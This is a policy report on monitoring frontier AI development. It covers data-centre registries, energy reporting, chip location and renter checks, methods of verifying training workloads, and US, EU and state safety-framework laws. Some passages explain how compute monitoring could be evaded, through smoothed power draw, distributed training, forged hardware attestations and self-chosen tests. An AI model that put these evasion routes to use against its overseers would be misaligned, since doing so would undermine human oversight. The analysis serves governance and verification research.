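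S. 5616 would have recorded only each data centre's location and the name of its owner. Officials would have known that each site was above the threshold but not by how much, so they could not have told a site with 100,000 H100s from one with a million. The 2023 order was better on this point because it also required reports of total computing power. Neither required owners to name their tenants, although the company that owns a building is often not the one training models in it.

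A register that could answer practical questions would need more entries:

| Entry | Why officials would need it |
|---|---|
| Location, owner and operator | To know whom to contact, and which state's or country's law applies |
| Number and type of chips | To calculate computing speed in any number format, even after the law's definition changes |
| Network speed within the site and to other sites | To judge whether several buildings could train one model together |
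| Power capacity, now and planned | To see expansion coming, and to check the reported number of chips |
| Each company that controls over a tenth of the chips | To connect the building with a developer |
| Share of chip time spent on training, serving customers and internal research | To notice a shift from selling AI to using it in-house |

The first five entries change slowly, so owners could file them once a year and update them after any important change. The last entry describes what the site is doing rather than what it could do. The owner may not know this, since a cloud company doesn't necessarily see what its tenants run, and the tenant would then have to supply the figure. Belfield proposes detailed but anonymised usage reports to auditors, limited to the largest data centres.

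Officials can find errors in some entries by comparing them with others. For example, an owner might report 50,000 H100s at a site that draws 140 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100,000. There may be a good explanation, such as other equipment in the same building, but officials would know to ask for one.

### Energy reports as a substitute

Governments already collect information about data centres for other reasons, and legislators want more of it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), H.R. 9183, a House bill introduced in June, would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report annually to the Environmental Protection Agency on their "full range of environmental impacts". The agency would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information. Senator Ed Markey introduced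 a Senate version the next day. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, although Democrats will then control both chambers and could reintroduce them.

The 50-megawatt line would work quite well for finding large AI sites. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including servers and cooling, 50 megawatts supports about 36,000 chips. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 81 days, so the line covers any single site that could train a model above that threshold faster on H100s. Newer chips, though, would do the same work with less power. The bill also counts connected facilities together, so an owner couldn't get under the line by splitting a site into several buildings.

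A government can learn very little about what a data centre does from its energy figures. A 140-megawatt site running all year uses about 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours. If the site has 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed, that is enough energy for about twelve 29-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP, but the owner could instead use it all to answer customers' questions. An annual report would also arrive long after such a training run had ended. It would not contain test results or security measures, and it might not name the developer.

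The EU collects data from much smaller sites. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report each year to a European database. They supply figures on energy, water, waste heat, data traffic, and server and storage capacity. But banks report on their data centres in the same way as AI laboratories do, and the public sees mostly totals for whole countries. Officials could use the database to list sites worth asking about if the office in charge of energy shared individual records with the office in charge of AI.

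State and local measures contribute less. California's governor signed seven data-centre bills in September 2026, three of which shift grid costs from households to operators. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which passed the House 417 to 3 before Senate Democrats blocked it, would have state regulators consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay for the grid upgrades they need. These measures deal with electricity bills, but planning applications reveal where a company wants to build and how much power it wants, often years before the chips arrive. A county that bans new data centres gets no application, and the company may build somewhere with weaker reporting rules.

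Energy reporting is a cheap way to start a register, but it can't replace one. It would help most where a government already has the legal power to ask about electricity but not about AI.

### Reporting internal use and automated research

Reports on training runs and data centres show officials what a company could be doing, but not whether AI systems have taken over much of its own research. California's SB 53 partly addresses this gap by requiring large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would require similar confidential reports to the Commerce Department.

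Companies write these risk reports in their own words, so a developer could say that it considers the risk from internal use low without mentioning that agents now run most of its experiments. Congress may require more. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

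Whoever drafts such a requirement will have to decide what companies should count. Several measures are possible:

| Measure | What it would show | Why two companies' figures may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Inference spending per researcher | How heavily staff rely on AI | Prices differ between companies and fall over time |
| Share of new code that AI wrote | How far AI has taken over programming | One company may count every line, another only finished changes |
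| Share of AI-written changes that no person reviewed | How much human oversight remains | A quick glance may count as a review |
| Length of tasks that agents finish without help | How much work staff can delegate | Companies choose different tasks |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | Whether research is making training more efficient | Companies may train on material similar to the test |

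OpenAI's published figures show the difficulty with the first measure, because they depend on the company's own prices. If those prices halved and researchers' usage stayed the same, $600 a day would become $300, and a reader might conclude that automation was declining. Reporting tokens instead would avoid this problem, but tokens from a small model and a large one don't represent the same amount of work.

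To work out the effect on research speed, officials would also need to know how fast AI does its share. If AI handles a share *a* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, while people do the rest at the old speed, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a ÷ s)

Two companies could both report that AI handles 80% of their research and still differ in how much AI speeds it up. If AI does its share ten times as fast as people would, research as a whole goes 3.6 times as fast. If AI is only twice as fast, research goes 1.7 times as fast. This calculation leaves out waiting time, since researchers may write an experiment in minutes and then wait weeks for chips to run it on.

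Officials would do better to track each company over time than to rank companies against one another. To make this possible, each company needs to keep its definitions fixed between reports, or recalculate old figures when it changes them. If the government supplied a fixed set of tasks, comparisons between companies would be fairer, at least until developers started training their models for those tasks.

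Hastings-Woodhouse recommends three triggers for reports from a hypothetical government-run AI project: a regular date such as the end of each quarter, a set increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), and the appearance of any capability on a list drawn up in advance. Private companies could use the same triggers. In the company safety plans that Hastings-Woodhouse compared in 2025, OpenAI tested its models again after every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew twelvefold in a year, OpenAI would run three rounds of tests and the others one each. A law that told companies to follow their own schedules would then give officials three times as much information from OpenAI as from either of the others.

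### Trade secrets, leaks, burden and unread reports

Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) called for the 2024 rule to be withdrawn, arguing that it would burden developers and threaten proprietary information. The threat to proprietary information depends on what companies must report. The address of a data centre that is visible from the road is of little use to a rival, but the start date and size of the next training run could be very useful. A foreign intelligence service would value a description of how a company protects its weights.

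BIS acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, although the proposed rule had companies send their first notices by ordinary email. A single office that held every developer's security plans would be an attractive target for spies. The best protection is to collect less information, since officials do not need weights, source code or training recipes for any of the purposes described here. They could also read detailed security documents on the company's premises instead of keeping copies. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to place staff inside frontier companies, which would make on-site reading easier, though staff who work there for long may adopt the company's views.

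Confidentiality also prevents the public from seeing whether officials act on the information they have. In August 2026, Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked BIS for the text of the administration's voluntary framework for disclosure and pre-release review, which an official had described as complete. Publishing rules like these reveals no company's secrets. A government can keep companies' answers confidential and still publish the questions, the number of companies that answered and the number of times it followed up. S. 5616 would have similarly required annual statistics on the number and outcomes of model reviews.

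The reporting burden looks small beside the cost of training a frontier model. BIS expected the 2024 rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take 5,000 hours a year in total. That is about two and a half full-time employees for the whole industry, or about 330 hours for each of 15 companies. The estimate may be low, because BIS could ask any follow-up question about safety or national security, and answering each one would take a lawyer as well as an engineer. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to using computing thresholds to decide who must report. A threshold set too low would waste more staff time than a badly worded question, but BIS could have raised the threshold as ordinary models grew.

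The worry that nobody will read the reports is harder to answer. Fifteen companies filing quarterly would produce only 60 reports a year, which a small team could handle, but it would be harder to find people who can tell from a developer's answers that something is wrong and who have the authority to act. Fist and colleagues recommend giving CAISI a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. A reporting law could also name an official who must respond in writing when a report shows that a company has crossed a set threshold, such as when it stops reviewing most of the code its agents write.

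A quarterly form is too slow for reporting an urgent discovery. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to get urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the average time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. A developer that finds a dangerous new ability in an internal model would need a similar channel, with someone on duty at the other end who understands the message.

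## Finding data centres and checking what they run

Reports on training runs and data centres are useful only if officials can tell when a company has filed a false report or none at all. To do that, they need to know where the chips are, who is using them and what they are computing. A satellite can locate a data centre without showing who uses it, and a cloud company can know a customer's name without knowing whether that customer is training a model or running one.

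### Where the chips are

Large data centres are hard to hide. A 140-megawatt site, enough for 100,000 H100 chips, needs a substation, backup generators and rows of cooling equipment, all of which appear in commercial satellite images. Epoch AI uses such images to estimate the size of the largest AI sites. Its analysts count the cooling units and fans, work out how much heat they can remove, and infer how much power the chips inside can draw. They compare the result with building permits, generator permits and company announcements.

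These estimates are rough because the same fan removes more heat when it turns faster, and because analysts may not know which chips are inside. Suppose analysts estimate from the cooling equipment that a site uses 140 megawatts, but the true figure could be 1.5 times higher or lower. The site could then hold from 67,000 to 150,000 H100s. If the chips might be a newer type that does twice as much work per watt, the upper figure rises to the equivalent of 300,000 H100s. An official could conclude that the site can train a frontier model, but could not check the owner's chip count. Epoch's database also covered only about 15% of the AI computing power that chip companies had delivered worldwide when it launched in November 2025.

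Ordinary images show what a company has built, and thermal images can show whether it is running. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal charity, published aerial thermal images of xAI's data centre in Memphis. They showed 33 of 35 gas turbines giving off heat, although the city's mayor had said only 15 were in use. But heat, like energy figures, reveals very little about what the chips are computing.

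For smaller sites, counting chips as they leave the factory is more practical. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, so new production is much easier to track than chips already sold. Officials could add up all sales, subtract the chips in known data centres and look for the rest. But if chipmakers had sold 5 million H100s and officials had found 98% of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough for a frontier training run.

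Sales records also tend to cover only the first buyer. Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identifier, recording each change of owner and auditing a random sample. Fist and colleagues want BIS to build a registry from chipmakers' customer records. A registry started today would still miss chips that have already been smuggled. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips have reached China, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026).

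Timing a chip's replies can also help to prove where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must go both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply does not show that the chip is far away, because congested networks and indirect routes also cause delay.

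Nvidia has built this check into a program called Fleet Intelligence. An Nvidia official compared its accuracy to that of other internet-based location services (Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*), which can usually identify the country but not the building. The program was originally optional, but in November 2026 Nvidia made it mandatory for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that want to be official partners. By default, it does not share a chip's location with Nvidia or the US government (Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube del sudeste*, 2026).

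Nvidia has since announced that it will require the program at all specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States and will use it to verify chips during BIS inspections. The program covers more than 100,000 chips so far, and Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing it (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would legally require location checks. As introduced in May 2025, it would apply to export-controlled chips within 180 days of enactment and require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers have circulated revised language from the bill for possible inclusion in the annual defence act. Congress had not passed the bill by 1 December 2026.

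Fist and colleagues argue that reliable checks would let the United States export more chips to friendly countries. But China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, which the company denies exist. A check that reveals only which country a chip is in would be easier to defend abroad than one that could also switch the chip off.

### Who is renting them

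If a Thai company buys chips legally, installs them in Thailand and rents them to a developer in Beijing, the chips will pass every location check. To learn about the developer, officials need a know-your-customer rule, which requires cloud companies to identify whoever rents large amounts of compute.

The Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud companies in January 2024. The companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and of those customers' real owners, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover American customers, and Commerce had not finalised it when President Biden left office.

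Chinese companies had found what looked like a gap in the export rules. An October 2023 rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) prohibited sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but left unclear whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became leading importers (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). In May 2026, BIS confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries need a licence for advanced chips wherever they are (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). The same guidance allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using chips they already had (BIS, 2026).

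BIS addressed rentals directly in an interim rule released on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles.

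That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Based on Nvidia's published speeds, it is only about 200 of the newer GB300s, which fit in three racks. So the threshold applies to customers far below the frontier. Running at 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

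An exporter can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, and if the data centre won't provide enough, the rule presumes that the exporter knew. The rule also covers access through intermediaries, counts linked sites together, and applies if a data centre starts serving a restricted customer after the chips arrive. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence.

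Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now generally need a licence, whoever the customer is. In the first five countries, companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports on the parties, products, quantities and destinations. With those reports, BIS would have the start of a chip registry in the countries where it most suspects smuggling.

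The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to tell companies that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. It now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered data centres whose main remote user was Chinese, and advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Congress could settle the question by passing the bill.

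Even if the rule survives, it only requires checks on who controls the customer, not on what the customer is building. Like the customer checks in S. 5616, it does not cover an American start-up that rents 50,000 chips. A rule that covered every customer above a high threshold would close this gap with little extra work, because a cloud company already knows who pays its largest bills. The threshold could be, for example, 10,000 H100s for a month, which at 40% of peak speed amounts to about 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold.

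### The case of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that observers regard as one of China's strongest. Days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of breaking American export rules. He said the company "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). In Fist and colleagues' stronger account of the claim, the White House said that K3 itself was trained on those Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the accusation (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

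The Information, a technology news site, gave a different account, reporting that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, and combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud companies because no single company had enough. Engineers then improved the connections between the separate data centres (Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*). Both accounts could be true, since a Chinese cloud company can operate data centres abroad.

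In November Bloomberg reported on financing documents that described a rental agreement, worth about $65 million, between Moonshot and the owner of 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the owner, which describes itself on its website as a drone distributor. The owner had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot can't have trained K3 on servers rented under this agreement, because the agreement dates from August, after the model's release.

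The two cases call for different checks. Chips in Thailand would have passed a location check, so only a customer check could have linked them to Moonshot. In Qingyang, a location check could have shown that the chips were in China. Satellites would not have helped there, since 32 servers hold about 256 chips and draw only roughly half a megawatt. The documents came to light because the owner had used the servers as security for a bank loan, so lenders' records may help investigators trace chips that have disappeared from sales records.

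The November rule would have required a licence for a large enough rental in Thailand, and the exporter would have had to ask about the data centre's customers. The rule would still have depended on the data centre's operator answering honestly. Even a signed contract with Moonshot would not have shown whether the company used the chips to train K3 or to answer users' questions.

### What the chips are computing

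Cloud bills are the easiest evidence to obtain. They show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which limits how much compute it could have used for training. A customer with 20,000 H100s for 60 days can't have used more than 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, and at 40% of peak speed it would have used about 4 × 10^25. The pattern of use can also help distinguish training from serving users, because training usually occupies a fixed block of chips for weeks, while user demand rises and falls each day. A developer that owns its data centre receives no bill, so officials would need its scheduling logs, which the developer itself controls.

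Power readings reveal more about the type of work. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then exchange results together, so the site's power use rises and falls in rhythm. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports swings of tens of megawatts. When a data centre serves users, small groups of chips work on separate requests, so total power use is much steadier. However, swings can damage the electricity grid, so operators have good reason to even them out, which also weakens the signal an inspector would look for.

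Researchers at MIT tested a related idea in 2022, using records of chip activity from a university cluster. Simple classifiers could identify most of the neural networks running on it, but nobody was trying to disguise their work. Even an accurate classifier would raise many false alarms if violations were rare. If an inspector applied a classifier that is right 95% of the time to 1,000 large jobs, ten of which were undeclared training runs, it would flag nine or ten of those runs and about 50 of the other jobs. An inspector could therefore use it to decide where to look, but not to prove a violation.

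Network traffic distinguishes training a model from running one more clearly. In the previous sections' examples, a site with 100,000 H100s running a 400-billion-parameter model could produce about 12 million tokens a second, or about 48 megabytes of text at four bytes per token. In ordinary training, groups of chips that each hold a copy of the model must combine their updates at every step. One set of updates takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending one set over a connection just fast enough for the text would take more than four and a half hours, and a training run needs many thousands of steps. An inspector who could verify that the links between groups of chips were this slow would have good evidence that the site was not doing conventional large-scale training.

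Power and network readings work less well for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating attempts and only periodically updates its weights. An agent that designs AI experiments also looks much like one that serves a customer in these readings, since both are inference. Officials therefore can't use them to tell how far a company has automated its own research, which is one of the main things they want to know.

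Spot checks can verify a company's account of its work. The data centre records each job's inputs and outputs, and a checker picks some at random and runs them again on a trusted machine. If a fraction *f* of the recorded work is false and the checker repeats *n* pieces, then:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the job records are false, rerunning 300 jobs chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, however large the data centre is. This assumes that rerunning a job always exposes a false record. In practice, identical calculations can give slightly different results on different chips, so the checker has to distinguish harmless variation from cheating.

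Karvonen and colleagues addressed this problem in *DiFR* (2025) by making the original run and the repeat use the same random choices. They then tried to detect a model that had been secretly compressed to 4-bit numbers. Given a random pair of outputs, one from the compressed model and one from the original, their test could tell which was which more than 99.9% of the time within 300 tokens. That experiment concerned inference, though, and a spot check can't find work that was never recorded, so an inspector also needs to account for all the time the chips were running.

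In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify training:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. The developer shows which training run produced the weights behind each fingerprint.
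5. Inspectors repeat short stretches of that run to check that the training record leads to those weights.

If the developer can't explain a fingerprint, it may have hidden a run. By the same sampling formula, if 1% of the chips carried fingerprints of a forbidden run, inspectors would need to examine about 300 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. The scheme also requires officials to track chip sales, because inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

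Researchers have tested parts of this on small language models. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) could detect a range of false training records, including those that had defeated earlier methods. Nobody has shown that it works for a frontier training run against a government or rich company determined to cheat. Belfield also describes a simpler check, which he attributes to Shavit, in which an auditor sends puzzles to random chips. A late answer suggests the chip is busy with something else, but doesn't show what it is doing.

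Some recent chips have secure hardware that can produce a signed statement identifying the code they are running, which an inspector could compare with a list of approved programs. This check is quick and doesn't expose the developer's data. But cloud companies use the technology mainly to protect customers from outsiders, whereas an inspector would have to worry about the data centre's owner, who can open the machines. In 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack showing that someone with physical access and inexpensive equipment could forge such statements. Seals, cameras and inspections would make forgery harder but would be more intrusive.

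The methods also differ in what they expose and how close they are to use:

| Method | What it exposes | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and usage records | The customer's identity and the scale of its work | Companies already keep them, but governments rarely see them |
| Power and network readings | When jobs run, and possibly the size of the model | Meters exist, but nobody has shown that they work against a cheating operator at scale |
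| Spot checks | Users' prompts and the model's weights, unless the checking machine is sealed | Laboratory tests, mostly on inference |
| Training snapshots | Weights and training data, unless the repeat run is sealed | Tests of parts of the scheme on small models |
| Secure hardware | A fingerprint of the code | On sale, but vulnerable to an owner with physical access |

### A consortium to develop the missing tools

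Fist and colleagues estimate that barely 50 people worldwide work on AI verification, even by an optimistic count. They also say that no organisation is responsible for having the technology ready in time. They propose an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, that would decide what governments may need to verify and by when, then pay teams to build the technology. It would also provide the hardware, which small teams can't afford. A single rack of current chips can cost more than $3 million, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions.

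The consortium's most useful activity might be a contest in which several teams each get a small cluster and sign mock agreements about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking their agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken theirs. This would test the methods against deliberate deception, which most of the experiments so far have not done. The consortium would also build a pilot data centre to combine the methods and show what they cost. Fist and colleagues point to Project Vela, an American research programme that developed ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests after the 1963 treaty that banned most of them.

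Even tens of millions of dollars is little compared with the cost of a frontier training run. Customers could also use some of the results to check that a cloud company runs the model they are paying for. The main risk is a conflict of interest, because AI companies would help design the tools for inspecting them and might favour methods that miss what they would rather not show. Offering outside teams prizes for defeating those methods would provide some protection, as would a rule that CAISI, rather than the companies, decides whether a method has passed.

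### What monitoring would still miss

Most of these methods work best when a developer trains its model in one place. Distributed training divides the work among several sites, and better algorithms are making this easier. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that matched ordinary training in their experiments while exchanging 500 times less data. A year later the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on chips spread across three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of California's threshold. But The Information's account of K3 suggests that a leading developer has already linked separate data centres for a much larger run.

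A developer that spread its chips across several sites could still be detected. If it divided 100,000 H100s equally among ten sites, each would draw 14 megawatts, and a registry or a customer check could link them. Sites too small for any rule to cover are a more serious problem. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. All of these options bring more people under surveillance, so they make sense only if distributed training becomes a practical route to dangerous models.

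Monitoring also becomes harder once a model has been trained. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Moonshot reportedly recommends running K3 on at least 64 server chips, which would fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre. The weights of the largest open models occupy about a terabyte, so a copy fits on a single disk. A government that relies on monitoring compute therefore has the best chance of influencing a dangerous model before or during training.

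Secret sites matter more for agreements between rival countries than for domestic law. An American company could hardly hide a 140-megawatt data centre from its own electricity supplier, but a foreign government could place chips in a military facility and refuse to let anyone in. Even an honest government might struggle to prove that it had no such site. Fist and colleagues want American intelligence agencies to search for undeclared data centres the way they track nuclear material. Such searches would provide less certainty than inspections, but the largest sites would still be difficult to conceal.

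Privacy depends on what information officials collect. The number of chips and hours a company rents reveals little about its users, whereas recorded prompts could contain medical questions, legal advice or a journalist's notes. Officials don't need prompts to find large training runs, and a sealed machine could carry out spot checks and report only whether the results matched. Still, a government that can see who rents computing power may be tempted to investigate political opponents or favour particular companies. A high reporting threshold would keep universities, newspapers and most businesses out of the records. A law could also limit how officials use the information and require them to log every search.

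Officials may also fail to use what they have. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, according to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The case then moved to the Justice Department. Commerce maintains it followed proper procedure. Commerce added Megaspeed to its export blacklist on 23 November 2026, after the case became a public scandal. Nvidia's Huang had said the company counted every chip at Megaspeed's sites, but Infobae reports that Nvidia would not say whether it had inspected the sites again, as it promised in December 2025.

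Barnett thinks weaknesses in monitoring equipment can be fixed later, but expects that chips that have already spread will be hard to track down. Governments can therefore wait for better workload checks more safely than they can delay a chip registry or customer checks for large rentals. Each month without those records adds chips and contracts that investigators may later have to trace through bank loans and resale invoices.

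## Published safety plans and the auditors who check them

Checks on chips can show officials that a company is training a large model, but not how the company will decide whether the model is safe to use. Most frontier developers describe that process in a safety framework, a written plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. A framework typically lists the dangers the company tests for, such as help with making a biological weapon. It also sets out which test results would trigger precautions, what those precautions are, and who decides on release.

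A law can require companies to publish a safety plan and follow it, or it can set a safety standard that every model has to meet. Suppose a developer's plan requires a biological test before each release but leaves the final decision to the chief executive. Skipping the test would break the first kind of law. But if the developer runs the test, learns that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and releases the model anyway, it has followed its plan, and the release would be illegal only under a safety standard set by law.

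American legislators have tried both approaches and mostly settled on publication. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the law firm ZwillGen, its successor, SB 53, also left out SB 1047's requirements for annual third-party audits, safety procedures before training and the ability to shut a model down completely. New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban on risky releases when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, which became law in March 2026 according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, removed the ban. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences from SB 53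 as minor but meaningful.

### What companies publish and who checks it

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and says how much outsiders were involved in them. The law also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't require anyone to check the documents before the model is released, but the state's attorney general can sue if a violation is discovered.

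Dunne (2026) reports in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires an independent third party to audit a developer's safety practices. No other American jurisdiction required this at the time.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to show compliance. Companies that sign it must send the EU AI Office their full safety framework, and a report on each model before putting it on the market. They publish only summaries of these documents, and only where the public needs them to assess or reduce risks. The European regulator therefore gets more information than California's, though the public may get less. Signatories choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Office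 can find that those criteria fall short of the act's requirements. Meta refused to sign the code, so it must show compliance another way.

| Law or code | Main public documents | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework and a report on each new model | Attorney general, after the fact | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Largely as in California | State officials, after the fact | Takes effect January 2027 |
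| Illinois SB 315 | Largely as in California | Independent auditor | Signed July 2026 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Summaries, where needed | EU AI Office, using the full documents | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Framework, model reports and redacted audit reports | Independent auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Bill |

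The laws' penalties differ far more than the documents they require. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that must publish a framework. New York can fine a company up to $3 million for repeated violations. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day counts as a separate violation, so a 90-day breach could cost $90 million. For the largest developers, an American state's fine would matter much less than the bad publicity and lawsuits that might follow.

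Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rates SB 53 "vague" on safety, accountability and governance, and "partial" on security and transparency. The law doesn't prohibit any release, require adversarial testing or create a dedicated regulator. The analysis acknowledges that these omissions reflect what California's politicians were willing to pass.

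### The evidence dilemma

The best argument for requiring disclosure first appears in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer. It holds that legislators face an "evidence dilemma", and the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule written today may not work, and ineffective rules tend to stay in place.
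2. Waiting for better evidence could leave society exposed to serious harm.
3. The companies hold much of the expertise and evidence that a good rule would need.
4. A duty to publish safety plans and test results produces evidence without fixing the details of a rule too early.
5. Public bodies can verify what the companies publish.
6. Legislators should therefore require disclosure now and use what they learn to write better rules later.

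The history of compute thresholds supports the first premise, since better algorithms steadily change what a fixed threshold covers. But the premise is a stronger argument against detailed technical rules than against simple ones. A duty to protect model weights from theft, for instance, would probably still work as the technology changes.

California has done least to make the fifth premise true. SB 53 gives officials documents and incident reports but no auditor to compare them with what happens inside the company. The conclusion also assumes that the evidence will arrive before the harm and that a legislature will act on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation disputes this in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that officials who learn of an imminent catastrophe through transparency rules would still need legal powers to respond, which SB 53 does not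 provide.

### Companies that write their own tests

One objection to the fourth premise is that companies choose the tests that produce the evidence. For example, two companies might promise extra safeguards if their models succeed at a dangerous task at least half the time. Each model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt. One company allows a single attempt, so it measures a success rate of 10%. The other allows ten attempts and counts the task as a success if any of them works, so it measures about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). Only the second company has to add safeguards, although both have followed their plans. A reader could spot the difference if both companies described their methods, but SB 53 wouldn't require either company to change its method.

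A publish-and-follow law also encourages vague promises. A developer that commits to a specific test by a specific date can be fined for missing it, but a promise of "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break. Companies may also change their plans. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act give a large developer 30 days to publish its reasons for a material change, so a company could weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model under the weaker version on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March.

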